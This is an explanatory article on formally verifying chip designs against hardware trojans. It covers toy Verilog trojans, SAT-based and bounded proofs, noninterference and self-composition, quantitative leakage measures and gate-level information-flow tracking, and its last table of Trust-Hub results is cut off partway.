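# Proving chip designs free of hardware trojans: formal verification, information-flow tracking and proof-carrying hardware

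## Hidden circuits in chip designs, and what a proof can rule out

A hardware trojan is a circuit that someone secretly adds to a chip to leak data or make the chip misbehave. No software update can remove it. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) note in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* that the remedy is a costly recall and a replacement chip, so early detection matters. Before manufacture, a chip's design is text, and engineers can try to prove statements about it mathematically.

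### From source code to silicon

Designers write a digital chip in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code names the chip's registers, which are small memory cells, and specifies how each one changes at each clock tick. Engineers call this description the register-transfer level, or RTL. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates, one-bit storage cells (flip-flops) and the wires between them. Layout software then places the gates and routes the wires, and a foundry makes the chip from the resulting layout. According to the documentation of Trust-Hub, a public collection of example trojans, an adversary at the RTL has full access to what a module does and can easily change it.

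Few companies write all of their own RTL. A large chip contains tens of ready-made blocks, called IP cores (for "intellectual property"), such as processors, memory controllers, encryption engines and network ports. Design houses typically buy most of them from other firms to cut research costs and finish sooner, as Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*. A core may arrive as RTL, as a netlist or as a finished layout. One segment of the IP market, which the company Arm dominates, had revenue of $1.413 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EDA And IP Numbers Up Again, But Numbers Are More Nuanced*.

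### The attacker, the trigger and the payload

A proof about a chip design is concerned with attackers who can alter the RTL or the IP core. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, describes three: a dishonest IP vendor, an insider at the design house, and an outsider who has broken into the development process. Each is a skilled chip engineer, and the altered core must fit into the customer's chip exactly as an unaltered one would. The proof does not cover trojans that the foundry adds later.

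The buyer of a design block usually has no golden model, a version known to contain no trojan, to compare it with. Often the buyer has no readable source either. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) reports that most purchased blocks come as finished layouts or encrypted files, which the buyer can use only as black boxes. To prove anything about the inside of such a block, the buyer must first get the source, or a proof, from the vendor.

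Most trojans have a trigger, which is the condition that activates the trojan, and a payload, which is the harm it then does. Some trojans are always on, but a trigger keeps the payload inactive during testing. The trigger may be a rare input value, a particular series of inputs, or a long period without activity on a wire. The payload may copy a key to a pin, add one to a result, or freeze a controller. A trojan is sequential if its trigger depends on state stored from earlier clock cycles. The trigger need not depend on the inputs. It can be a counter started by the reset signal, as Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*.

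### A trojan in a few lines of code

Take a small block that combines 8 bits of data with an 8-bit key by XOR, an operation that outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. A "ready" pin shows when the result is valid. A 32-bit counter starts at zero on reset and counts clock cycles. Two versions of the block each contain a trojan:

```
always @(posedge clk)                     // at every clock tick
  if (reset) count <= 0;
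  else       count <= count + 1;          // 32-bit counter

assign fire  = (count == 32'hFFFFFFFF);   // trigger: all ones

// version A
assign ready = fire ? key[0] : done;
assign out   = data ^ key;

// version B
assign ready = done;
assign out   = fire ? key : (data ^ key);
```

The notation `fire ? x : y` means x when the trigger is active and y otherwise, and `done` is the honest ready signal. In version A, key bit 0 appears on the ready pin for one cycle when the counter is all ones. In version B the whole key appears on the data output in that cycle, in place of the XOR result. (XOR with a fixed key is a toy. Anyone who knows the data and sees the output can work out the key. It stands in for a real cipher such as AES, where that does not work.)

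Both versions closely resemble trojans in the Trust-Hub collection. Nahiyan and colleagues list AES-T900, which leaks the key through a separate covert circuit, and RSA-T300, which sends the key out through the ordinary ciphertext port. Each is triggered by a counter.

The block has 16 input bits, which allow 65,536 combinations of data and key. A simulation running at 1,000 cycles per second can test them all in just over a minute, and every output will be correct because the counter is still far from the trigger value. Reaching the trigger takes 2^32 (4,294,967,296) cycles, or about 50 days at the same speed.

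The figure of 1,000 cycles per second is realistic for a block that sits inside a large chip. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GSIM*, measured the widely used simulator Verilator at about 900 cycles per second on XiangShan, a large open-source processor. Their own simulator ran the same job about seven times faster, which would cut the 50 days to roughly a week. On a very small processor built by a student, Verilator reached about 900,000 cycles per second. At that speed the trigger fires after 80 minutes, so an engineer who simulates the toy block alone would see it fire. But an attacker needs to add only sixteen more bits to the counter to stretch the 80 minutes to about ten years, and a finished chip running at a billion cycles per second would still reach the trigger in a little over three days.

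A test that reaches the cycle must also detect the error. In version A, the ready pin is wrong for a single cycle, and only if key bit 0 differs from the correct value. Engineers miss many errors that nobody tried to hide. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects, verification took about half of project time, yet the share of chips that work at the first manufacturing attempt was still falling.

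One way to look for trojans is to find code that the tests never exercised, a method called unused circuit identification. Guo, Dutta and colleagues discuss it in *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation*. The method relies on the attacker choosing a rare event as the trigger, and other researchers have designed trojans that defeat it.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof establishes that a precisely stated property holds for a model of the design on all inputs, whereas a test shows only that the design behaved well on the inputs tried. The model, the property and the set of inputs each limit what the buyer learns from a proof, and the property is the easiest to get wrong.

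Suppose an engineer states the property "in every cycle, `out` equals `data` XOR `key`". Version B violates this property, but a correct tool will prove that version A satisfies it. Version A still contains a trojan, which the proof misses because the property does not mention the `ready` pin. To catch it, the engineer has to state a property such as "changing the key never changes `ready`", which is an instance of what security researchers call noninterference.

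Proofs usually rely on a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. A circuit is translated into such a formula gate by gate. For example, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three conditions that must all hold: c is false or a is true; c is false or b is true; and c is true or a is false or b is false. Guo and colleagues describe the standard way to compare a specification with an implementation. Both receive the same inputs, an XOR gate joins their outputs, and the solver searches for values that make that gate output 1. Any such values are a counterexample, a case in which the specification and implementation disagree. If none exist, the two are equivalent.

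For version B, the formula has 48 input variables: 8 for the data, 8 for the key and 32 for the counter. That makes about 281 trillion combinations, but the solver doesn't have to try them one by one. The outputs can differ only if `fire` is 1, and `fire` is 1 only if every counter bit is 1, so the solver can set those 32 variables immediately. One possible answer is a counter of all ones, data 1 and key 0, for which the trojan-free design outputs 1 and the design with the trojan outputs 0. However, Guo and colleagues warn that this kind of check can break down on large blocks whose specification and implementation have very different structures, and on arithmetic circuits that handle wide numbers.

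That query left the counter free to take any value. Bounded model checking, a common alternative, starts from the reset state, with the counter at zero, and checks whether the property can fail within the next k cycles. The tool makes k copies of the circuit's logic, links the registers of each copy to the next, and passes the chain to the solver. A clean result proves that no input sequence of length k or less breaks the property. For the running example, a clean result at k = 1,000 is correct but nearly worthless, because exposing the trojan would take a chain of more than four billion copies.

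Nahiyan and colleagues showed the effect on a benchmark trojan that waits for four particular plaintexts in the right order. A commercial formal tool found it easily. They then added a 20-bit counter that delayed the payload until about a million cycles after the fourth plaintext, and the tool failed to detect the trojan. The counter enlarged the circuit by 0.4 percent. The delay was 4,096 times shorter than in the running example.

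An unbounded result covers every cycle. One way to get one is to leave the counter's starting value free, as in the first query. Duque Antón and colleagues call this a symbolic starting state. The solver may start from any state, including one with the counter at all ones, so it doesn't have to step through the four billion cycles that lead there. But it can also start from a state that the real chip can never enter, and report a violation that could never happen. The toy counter passes through every value, so the violation reported here is real.

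A proof about RTL carries over to the netlist only if synthesis preserves the behaviour. Krieg found that it did not for the benchmark AES-T800. The trigger waits for four plaintexts in RTL simulation, but after synthesis the trigger signal rose as soon as the reset ended. This happened because simulators and synthesis tools treat the trigger's code differently.

### The Trust-Hub benchmarks

According to Krieg, nobody had reported a real hardware trojan attack as of 2023. Researchers therefore have to test their methods on trojans that other researchers invented, and for well over a decade most have taken them from the Trust-Hub collection. Shakya and colleagues, who helped build the collection, say it was created because each group had been testing on trojans it had made itself, which might suit its own method, and nobody could compare the results.

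Their 2017 inventory lists 51 trojans as RTL, 25 as gate-level netlists and 12 as layouts. The host designs include AES and RSA encryption cores, small microcontrollers, a serial port, an Ethernet controller and several standard test circuits from 1989 whose names begin with "s". Of the trojans, 24 leak information and 34 deny service. The documentation gives each trojan's location and effect, and many come with a clean version of the design and a test that activates the trigger. Krieg later counted 106 benchmarks. Nearly every experiment uses this collection because no other is as systematic.

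The designs are small. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists gate counts for 16 of the netlists, and the 30 that Whitten and colleagues used together contain fewer than 57,000 gates. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) found that public benchmarks are at least a hundred times smaller than commercial designs.

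| Design | Gates per netlist | Source |
|---|---|---|
| RS232 serial port | about 215 (average of 7) | Xiao and colleagues |
| s15850 | 2,182 | Xiao and colleagues |
| s38584 | about 6,500 (average of 2) | Xiao and colleagues |
| 10-gigabit Ethernet controller | about 102,000 components | Shakya and colleagues |
| Typical public benchmark | 1,000 to 10,000 | Popryho and colleagues |
| Production chip | 1 million to 100 million | Popryho and colleagues |

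The benchmarks also contain fewer independent designs than their number suggests, because Trust-Hub puts many trojans into the same host. Xiao and colleagues measured how this affects detectors that learn from examples. One scored 0.946 out of 1 on a combined measure of hits and false alarms when its training data included gates from the same hosts, and 0.464 when it did not. A prover does not learn from examples, so it gains no such advantage. Still, as evidence that a prover scales, success on two dozen trojans in one AES core is closer to one success than to two dozen.

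Krieg examined 83 of the benchmarks and judged that only three would work as real trojans. All of the AES ones add files, modules or pins that a customer might notice. For many of the netlists, he used a SAT solver to look for inputs that would fire the trigger, and in almost every case it found none. His standard for stealth is strict, and some of the flaws he counts, such as mixed tabs and spaces, don't help a formal tool find a trojan. An extra output pin does, because "the key must not reach this new pin" is a far easier property to think of than one about a pin that was always there. A trojan that can never fire does no harm, so a prover that reports no violation is right, even though the result would count as a miss under the benchmark's label.

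Popryho and colleagues tested whether the difference in size matters in practice. They inserted trojan-like but harmless patterns into seven designs, the largest with 1.78 million nodes, and ran three learning-based detectors that they had trained on Trust-Hub. One detector could not process the four largest designs. The best of the three reached an accuracy between 49 and 70 percent and did not locate the exact trigger logic. Formal tools fail for different reasons. According to Popryho and colleagues, the main ones are that the number of possible states grows too fast on industrial blocks with deep sequential logic, and that somebody has to write and maintain the properties.

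## Noninterference: what "no unintended data path" means

To rule out leaks, engineers usually specify some form of noninterference, which means that changing a secret must never change what an outsider can see. A vendor might instead promise that a block has "no unintended data path" from its key to its pins. That promise is too strict if it refers to wires. In `assign pin = key[0] & ~key[0];`, a path runs from the key to the pin, but the pin is always 0, so nobody can learn anything from it. The promise should be that the key cannot change the pin's value unless the design intends it to.

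### The definition

Take a combinational block, which has gates but no registers, so its output depends only on its present inputs. Split the inputs into a public part p and a secret part s, and write f for the function that the block computes. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, state the condition in one line:

```
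for all p, s, s':   f(p, s) = f(p, s')
```

Noninterference means that changing the secret while the public inputs p stay fixed never changes the output. Two secrets that produce different outputs for the same p are enough to refute it.

Registers complicate this. A trojan can copy the key into a register now and put it on a pin an hour later, and in that later cycle the pin depends on the register, not on the key input. For a sequential design, the definition therefore compares whole histories of inputs, called traces:

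```
for all K, and for all pairs of input traces:
  if p(k) = p'(k) in every cycle k up to K,  then y(K) = y'(K)
```

Here y is the output that the outsider sees. Both runs start from the same state, except that registers holding the secret may differ.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for computers that several people share. Its definition requires that if you remove every command one group of users gave from any sequence of commands, the other group still sees the same output. A chip's key input can't be removed in this way because it carries some value in every cycle, so the hardware definition compares two values instead.

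No single run can show a violation of noninterference. Suppose version A of the running example reaches its trigger cycle with key bit 0 equal to 1, and the ready pin goes to 1. A correct block might do the same. The leak becomes visible only when this run is compared with a second one, with the same data and a different key, in which the pin stays at 0. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the general theory of such properties, which apply to sets of runs rather than individual runs. Noninterference for a deterministic circuit belongs to a class they call 2-safety, because two finite runs are enough to show any violation.

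They also describe a problem with specifications that leave something undecided. A specification might let the implementer choose whether a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same for every secret, so in one sense the specification is secure, but an implementation that always outputs the secret bit also satisfies it. RTL can leave choices open in a similar way, when the code marks a value as "don't care" and the synthesis tool picks one. The two-run definition avoids the problem if the prover allows these values to differ between the runs, because the outputs must then agree whatever the tool picks later.

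The same formula covers integrity, which concerns tampering. If s is an untrusted input and y is something that must stay trustworthy, the condition becomes "changing the untrusted input never changes y". The survey *Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, 2020) illustrates both properties with an encryption core, where confidentiality means that the key and plaintext must not affect the ready signal, and integrity means that a user's input must not affect the key register. Isolating two components requires the condition to hold in both directions.

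### Data, control and timing

Information can leave a circuit in several ways, and some are harder to see in the source code than others:

```
assign pin  = secret;                         // explicit flow
assign pin  = secret ? a : b;                 // implicit flow
assign done = (timer >= (secret ? 8 : 2));    // timing flow
```

In an explicit flow, the circuit moves the secret to the output pin or computes the output from it. In an implicit flow, the secret only decides which of two public values, `a` or `b`, reaches the pin. An observer who knows that `a` is 1 and `b` is 0 can then infer the secret from the pin. Synthesis turns the choice into a multiplexer made of ordinary gates, and as Hu and colleagues point out, the implicit flow then looks the same as an explicit one.

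In the timing example, `timer` counts cycles since the start of a job. The `done` signal rises after either two cycles or eight, so an engineer who checks only its final value will miss the leak. The trace definition catches the leak because it compares the outputs in every cycle K, and the two runs differ from cycle 2 to cycle 7. Real designs often mix these kinds of flow. In a simple implementation of RSA encryption, the key determines the ciphertext, as it should, but also how long the computation takes.

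Noninterference here concerns only logical values. *Gate-Level Information Flow Tracking for Security Lattices* (Hu, Mu and colleagues, 2014) explicitly excludes leaks through power consumption and electromagnetic radiation, which do not appear in a model of zeros and ones.

### Two copies of one design

A model checker normally examines one run at a time, so it can't check noninterference directly. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, dealt with the same difficulty for software by composing a program with a copy of itself. For the toy block, the construction looks like this:

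```
block one (clk, reset, data, key1, ready1, out1);
block two (clk, reset, data, key2, ready2, out2);

assert property (@(posedge clk) ready1 == ready2);
```

Both copies receive the same data, clock and reset, but the solver may choose the two keys freely. If it finds two keys that make the ready pins differ, those keys demonstrate a leak. If no such keys exist, the key never influences the ready pin. This turns a property of pairs of runs into an ordinary property of one larger circuit. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this always works for 2-safety, and that k copies suffice when a violation takes k runs to show. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) later extended self-composition to a wider class of properties.

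The check compares two copies of the same design, so the buyer needs no golden model. However, the circuit to verify is twice the size of the original. Taint tracking uses a single copy and labels its signals, but it produces false alarms.

For version A, the property fails when both counters are at all ones and bit 0 is 0 in one key and 1 in the other, because the ready pins are then 0 and 1. As with an ordinary property, the solver finds this counterexample quickly only from a symbolic starting state.

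But the engineer must add one constraint to the symbolic start, namely that the two counters are equal. Otherwise the solver can put one counter at all ones and the other at zero, and report a difference that has nothing to do with the key. (A check that gives the copies different histories on purpose answers another question, whether stored state can change a result.)

### When the output is supposed to depend on the key

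We can try to catch version B by adding `assert property (@(posedge clk) out1 == out2);`. The solver immediately returns a counterexample, with data 0 and keys 0 and 1, but it returns the same one for the block without a trojan. Every correct cipher violates noninterference at the ciphertext because its output depends on the key, so the failed proof doesn't show whether the block contains a trojan.

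The engineer therefore has to permit some flow without permitting all of it, by declaring an exception called a declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort proposals for doing this by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy that specifies only one of these can leave a gap. Their example is a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If the attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number.

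For a cipher core, the simplest exception is for the ciphertext port. Hu, Mu and colleagues do this in their threat model, where a violation occurs when a private key reaches any output other than the ciphertext. Version A fails this test, as it should. Version B passes because it misbehaves only on the exempt port, and the Trust-Hub trojan RSA-T300 would pass for the same reason.

A finer exception releases a particular value rather than a whole port. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers have the programmer declare certain expressions public. The rule requires equal outputs from any two runs that start with equal public inputs and equal values for the declared expressions. In the paper's example, a program may publish the average of a list of salaries. One version leaks employee 1's salary by copying it over every other salary before computing the average.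 Suppose employees 1 and 2 earn 2 and 3 in one run and 3 and 2 in the other. The true average is the same in both runs, but the program publishes 2 in the first and 3 in the second, so the rule rejects it.

This works because an average hides most of the information about its inputs. The toy block declares `data ^ key`, which reveals the key to anyone who knows the data. If two runs have equal data and equal values of `data ^ key`, their keys are also equal, so their outputs must agree and version B passes. Version A would pass too, unless the engineer keeps a separate, unrelaxed property for the ready pin. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the general loophole, in which a program allowed to release an invertible function of a secret may release the secret itself.

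The loophole is narrower with AES. Two different keys can encrypt some plaintext to the same ciphertext, and a trojan like version B would then output two different keys where the rule requires equal outputs. But the solver must first find such a pair, which takes about 2^64 encryptions with the standard method for 128-bit ciphertexts. In practice, the tool would neither find a violation nor prove that there is none.

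The engineer can also declare a place. Suppose the tool cuts the wire that leaves the XOR and feeds the same free value c into both copies at that point. The honest block's output is then simply c, and it passes. Version B becomes `fire ? key : c`, and the copies disagree as soon as `fire` is 1. That looks like the answer, until the attacker writes version B differently:

```
assign out = (fire ? 8'h00 : data) ^ key;
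```

Zero XOR the key is the key, so this line behaves exactly like version B, but it passes after the cut because its output comes straight from the XOR. Sabelfeld and Sands list as a basic principle that a definition of security should give the same verdict on two programs that behave the same. A definition that relies on a declared place violates this principle. This is a serious weakness against a dishonest vendor, who chooses how to write the code. The same trick works for AES, whose first step is an XOR with the key. The trojan feeds in zeros and skips the remaining steps.

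Both forms of version B do violate the functional property "`out` equals `data` XOR `key`". The buyer can write this kind of property for a published standard such as AES, but there may be no specification to check a proprietary block against.

Another option is to forbid only timing flows and allow flows through values. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists such properties for AES and RSA cores, where the key and plaintext may affect the ciphertext but not when it is ready. Similarly, a floating-point divider's result must depend on its operands, but its running time need not. On a block with a ready signal, the engineer can keep the assertion `ready1 == ready2` and drop the one about `out`. Version A then fails, but version B passes again because its wrong value arrives at the correct time.

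### Measuring the leak in bits

Quantitative information flow replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. A common measure is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before seeing anything, the attacker's best guess is the most probable secret:

```
before:   V  = max over s of P(s)
after:    V' = sum over outputs y of (max over s of P(y, s))
leakage:  log2(V' / V) bits
```

Shannon's mutual information, the more familiar measure, can mislead here. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, notes that it does not give very satisfactory security guarantees. For example, a chip that always reveals one bit of an 8-bit key and a chip that reveals the whole key in one run out of eight, and otherwise nothing, both leak one bit on average by Shannon's measure. But an attacker with one guess succeeds 0.8 percent of the time against the first chip and 12.8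 percent against the second.

For the toy block, suppose the attacker sees `out` but not the data, and all data values are equally likely. The trojan-free block then leaks zero bits, because its output is equally likely to be anything whatever the key is. Version B leaks all eight bits in its trigger cycle. The measure can therefore distinguish a correct cipher from a broken one at `out`, where noninterference could not. But if the attacker looks at one random cycle, the chance of hitting the trigger is 1 in 2^32, so the leakage is less than a ten-millionth of a bit, and a tool that ignores small leaks would miss it.

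Calculating leakage exactly is infeasible for a whole design. *QFlow* (Reimann, Hanel and colleagues, 2021) cuts the circuit into pieces with at most five input bits each, computes a leakage factor for each piece, and multiplies the factors along each path. Its alarm threshold of 0.015 bits per key bit comes from a correct AES core reduced to two rounds. The tool found every leaking key bit in the Trust-Hub AES trojans, taking about four minutes or less per design. Key bits that a trojan leaked continuously scored 1, while those that passed only through the cipher itself averaged 0.00027. AES-T400, which waits for a particular input and then leaks the key one bit at a time as a radio signal, scored 0.183.

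The approximations are the weak point. An earlier tool, QIF-Verilog, adds uncertainty for each operation on the secret, so when Reimann and colleagues split a key into pieces and rejoined them unchanged, it rated the key as better hidden than before. Their claim that their own tool, QFlow, never underestimates leakage rests on experiments, so a low score is evidence of low leakage but doesn't prove it.

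Measuring a leak that depends on a rare trigger takes more than one number. *Quantitative Information Flow for Hardware* (Reimann, Erdönmez et al., 2022) reports both how likely the secret is to become visible and how much of it an observer learns when it does. For AES-T1700, whose trigger is an internal counter, the likelihood was below 10^-40, but the amount was 1, meaning a complete leak. The product of the two would have been too small to flag the leak. When the researchers let the tool set internal conditions, including the counter, the likelihood rose to about 0.0025. The tool does not check whether these conditions can hold at the same time, so it can also report a leak that could never happen, as can an analysis that starts from a symbolic state.

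### Trojans that leak nothing through the logic

Some Trust-Hub trojans leak data through physical effects, for example by driving a wire as an antenna or by drawing extra power. Checking a logical property can still catch the circuit that produces the effect. In the survey by Hu and colleagues, the property for AES-T100 is that the key must not reach the antenna signal, and the one for AES-T400 is that it must not reach a certain shift register. Each property refers to a part that the attacker added, so an engineer who did not already know about the trojan would have to check every register in the design, and many registers in a cipher legitimately depend on the key.

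Noninterference does not cover denial of service. Suppose a trojan holds the ready pin at 0 forever once the counter reaches all ones. It does so for every key, so the two copies agree in every cycle and the proof succeeds. Trojans that deny service outnumber those that leak in the Trust-Hub inventory. Ruling them out requires what Clarkson and Schneider call guaranteed service, the property that every request eventually gets a response. This property concerns single runs, so checking it needs no second copy, but no finite run can refute it, because the response might still come. Engineers can instead require a response within a fixed number of cycles, which a finite run can refute.

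Noninterference checks can also miss wrong results. If version B put zero on `out` in its trigger cycle instead of the key, the output in that cycle would contain no secret, so it would be safer than the correct result by every measure of leakage. The integrity form of noninterference helps only when the trigger comes from an untrusted input that should not affect the result, such as a debug port. A counter that starts at reset is not an input, and the data are supposed to affect the result. To catch this trojan, the engineer has to specify the correct result.

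## Gate-level information-flow tracking

Gate-level information-flow tracking (GLIFT) checks for leaks in a single run of one copy of the design. It gives every bit in the circuit a taint bit, which is 1 if the secret may have influenced the original bit and 0 otherwise. To check that the key never reaches the ready pin, an engineer sets the key's taint to 1 and the taint of all other inputs to 0, then checks whether the ready pin's taint can ever become 1.

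Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues introduced the method in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (2009) to build a processor that tracks which data are trusted. They did not intend it for finding trojans, and they expressly excluded untrusted hardware from their threat model. Earlier processors of this kind attached a tag to each word of memory and marked a result as tainted if any operand was tainted. Tiwari and colleagues observed that this rule is too cautious for single gates, because the value on one input can make the other input irrelevant.

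### The rule for one gate

The output of an AND gate with inputs a and b should be tainted if changing the tainted inputs, while the untainted ones stay fixed, could change the output. If only b is tainted, the output should be tainted when a is 1, because it then equals b, but not when a is 0, because it is then 0 whatever b is. This gives the term `a & b_t`, where `b_t` is the taint of b. Swapping the inputs gives `b & a_t`.

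If both inputs are tainted, they can change together, so the output can always change. This adds the term `a_t & b_t`. The term matters when both inputs are 0, because changing only one leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1.

In 2011 Hu, Oberg and colleagues, in *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking*, wrote out the full table for the AND gate, which has 16 rows of values and taints. The output is tainted in eight of them, while the older rule would taint it in twelve. They also proved the rules for the other basic gates:

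```
NOT         o = ~a           o_t = a_t
AND         o = a & b        o_t = (a & b_t) | (b & a_t) | (a_t & b_t)
OR          o = a | b        o_t = (~a & b_t) | (~b & a_t) | (a_t & b_t)
XOR         o = a ^ b        o_t = a_t | b_t
multiplexer o = s ? a : b    o_t = (s & a_t) | (~s & b_t)
                                   | (s_t & (a_t | b_t | (a ^ b)))
flip-flop   q <= d           q_t <= d_t
```

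An inverter's output always depends on its input, so the taint passes unchanged. An OR gate works like an AND gate, except that an untainted 1, rather than an untainted 0, blocks taint from the other input. An XOR gate never blocks taint, because flipping either input always flips the output. A flip-flop stores the taint with the value and outputs both one cycle later.

The multiplexer passes on the taint of whichever input it selects. If the select line s is tainted, the output is tainted unless the data inputs a and b are both untainted and equal, because s then has no effect on the output.

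Because the rules use values as well as taints, a circuit can lose its taint. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a one-bit counter that flips every cycle and returns to 0 on reset. Its output feeds back into its input, so under the older rule it would stay tainted forever once untrusted data reached it. Under the AND rule, an untainted reset signal sets the counter to 0 and clears the taint.

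### A companion circuit for the whole design

In principle, the derivation for the AND gate works for a block of any size. For each combination of input values and taints, one checks whether the tainted inputs can change the output. But the table of these combinations has 2^(2n) rows for a block with n inputs. The processor that Tiwari and colleagues built has 769 bits of state, so a table of its values alone would have about 2^769 rows.

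GLIFT therefore works gate by gate. After synthesis, a program adds the matching taint rule for each gate in the netlist, a second flip-flop for each flip-flop and a second memory for each memory. It connects the added parts in the same pattern as the originals. The work grows in proportion to the number of gates. However, the combined circuit can report flows that don't exist. For example, a multiplexer built from AND, OR and NOT gates raises a false alarm when the select line is tainted and both data inputs are an untainted 1.

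In version A of the running example, the line `assign ready = fire ? key[0] : done` becomes four gates: a NOT gate, two AND gates and an OR gate. The key is tainted, and everything else starts untainted. The 32 counter bits depend only on the reset signal and on each other, so they stay untainted, and so does `fire`. The taints are then as follows:

| Signal | Trigger off (`fire` = 0) | Trigger on (`fire` = 1) |
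|---|---|---|
| `fire & key[0]` | 0, because an untainted 0 blocks the key | 1 |
| `~fire & done` | 0 | 0 |
| `ready`, the OR of the two | 0 | 1 |

If we combine the gates' rules and simplify, the taint of the ready pin is exactly `fire`. An engineer who doesn't know the trojan exists can find its trigger condition by using a solver to work out when the ready pin becomes tainted.

The multiplexer rule also detects implicit flows, in which the secret is the select line. Tools that analyse source code can miss these flows. *Qihe* (2026) presents a tool that analyses Verilog without running it and follows only explicit flows. Of 19 benchmark designs with a specified source and sink, it missed four, in all of which the information travelled through control decisions.

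### Why no digital flow escapes

An analysis is sound if it misses no real flow. GLIFT is sound because, when two runs of the same circuit have equal public inputs and different keys, any wire whose value differs between the runs has taint 1 in both.

Any circuit input that differs between the two runs is tainted, because only the key differs and the engineer has tainted it. Now suppose the same is true of the two inputs of an AND gate, and that the gate outputs 1 in one run and 0 in the other. In the run with output 1, both inputs are 1. At least one of them is 0 in the other run, so it is tainted, and a tainted input next to a 1 taints the output. In the run with output 0, one or both inputs are 0. If only one is 0, it differs between the runs and is tainted, while the other input is 1, so the output is tainted. If both are 0, both differ and are tainted, so the term `a_t & b_t` taints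 the output.

The same reasoning applies to the other gates, and a flip-flop carries both a difference and its taint into the next cycle. So the statement holds for every wire in every cycle, including the pin the engineer is watching. The argument requires that every loop in the circuit passes through a register, as in ordinary clocked designs, and that each register starts either with the same value in both runs or with taint 1.

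Fan and colleagues state the result in terms of noninterference. If two runs agree on all public inputs but differ at the sink (the signal to protect), then taint tracking on either run alone must mark the sink as tainted. This covers timing leaks, because they make the sink differ between the runs in at least one cycle.

The guarantee covers only labelled secrets. A constant has taint 0, so if the vendor has built a secret number into the core and the engineer doesn't label it as a source, the tool will not report when the number reaches a pin.

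Gate-level tracking misses physical side channels because it follows information only through the wires and gates in the netlist. Suppose a trojan uses one key bit to switch a bank of idle flip-flops on and off, and an attacker reads the bit from the chip's power consumption. The flip-flops are tainted, but so are thousands of others in a correct cipher, so their taint doesn't expose the trojan. The supply current has no taint bit because the netlist doesn't represent it. Tiwari and colleagues exclude power and radio emissions because, they say, many circuit-level methods already deal with them.

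### Simulation, proof and tracking on the chip

*Understanding Information Flow in Real Hardware with GLIFT*, a UCSB page by the group that invented the method, says the taint signals can be used in static analysis, in SAT solvers or as real hardware. Engineers also simulate them.

In simulation, the design and its companion circuit run together on ordinary test inputs. Fan and colleagues describe taint tracking as widely used for security testing in simulation, in both industry and research. It can detect a leak from the run in which it happens, without a second run using another key, and the taint shows the cycle and pin where the leak occurs. But the test still has to reach the trigger. In version A, the taint of the ready pin stays 0 until the counter reaches all ones, so a simulation that stops earlier doesn't detect the leak.

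To prove there is no leak, the engineer gives the design and the companion circuit to a solver or model checker with the property "the taint of `ready` is always 0". Because the analysis is sound, proving this property for all inputs and reachable states rules out any digital flow from the key to the pin.

A check that starts from a symbolic state also needs starting values for the registers' taint bits. If the solver can choose them freely, it can mark the counter as tainted and report a leak that doesn't exist. If they all start at 0, a one-cycle check misses a trojan that copied the key into a spare register in an earlier cycle. The safe approach is to fix a taint bit at 0 only if a separate proof shows that it can never become 1, and to leave the others free.

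The companion circuit can also go into the chip, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their processor, which they built on a programmable chip. The tracking logic added 70 percent to the area and lowered the clock speed from 131 to 129 megahertz. The effect on programming was larger, because an ordinary conditional jump on untrusted data taints the program counter and, soon afterwards, every register. So the processor has no conditional jumps, and its loops run a fixed number of times. AES encryption took 1,082,207 instructions, compared with 12,807 on a commercial processor of similar size.

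Hu and colleagues, in their paper on security lattices, argue that critical systems should have tracking logic on the chip, because checking every state of a large design in advance takes too long or is impossible. Such a chip could catch version A in the cycle when it leaks. Until then, the chip's taint signals don't show whether the trojan is there, so a buyer who wants to know before manufacture needs the proof.

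### Eleven trojans from Trust-Hub

Hu, Mao and colleagues (2016) were, to their knowledge, the first to use GLIFT against trojans, in *Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking*. They assumed they had the core's RTL or netlist but knew nothing about the trigger or payload. The companion circuit is ordinary Verilog or VHDL, so they could use commercial verification tools, whereas earlier proof methods required engineers to rewrite the design in a formal language.

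Their properties are short. Each one marks some inputs as HIGH (taint 1) and the rest as LOW (taint 0), then asserts the label of another signal. For confidentiality, the key is HIGH and an output that should not depend on it must stay LOW. For integrity, the key is LOW, all other inputs are HIGH, and the key register must stay LOW, which means nothing from outside can overwrite it.

The team applied the method to eleven Trust-Hub designs:

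| Design | Payload | Trigger | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T100 | Key through a spread-spectrum covert channel | Always on | 408 s |
| AES-T1000 | Same | Single input | 409 s |
| AES-T1100 | Same | Input sequence | 406 s |
| AES-T1200 | Same | Counter | 410 s |
| AES-T400 | Key through a radio signal | Single input | 404 s |
| AES-T1600 | Same | Input sequence | 397 s |
| AES-T1700 | Same | Counter | 411 s |
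| RSA-T100 | Key through the ciphertext | Single input | 319 s |
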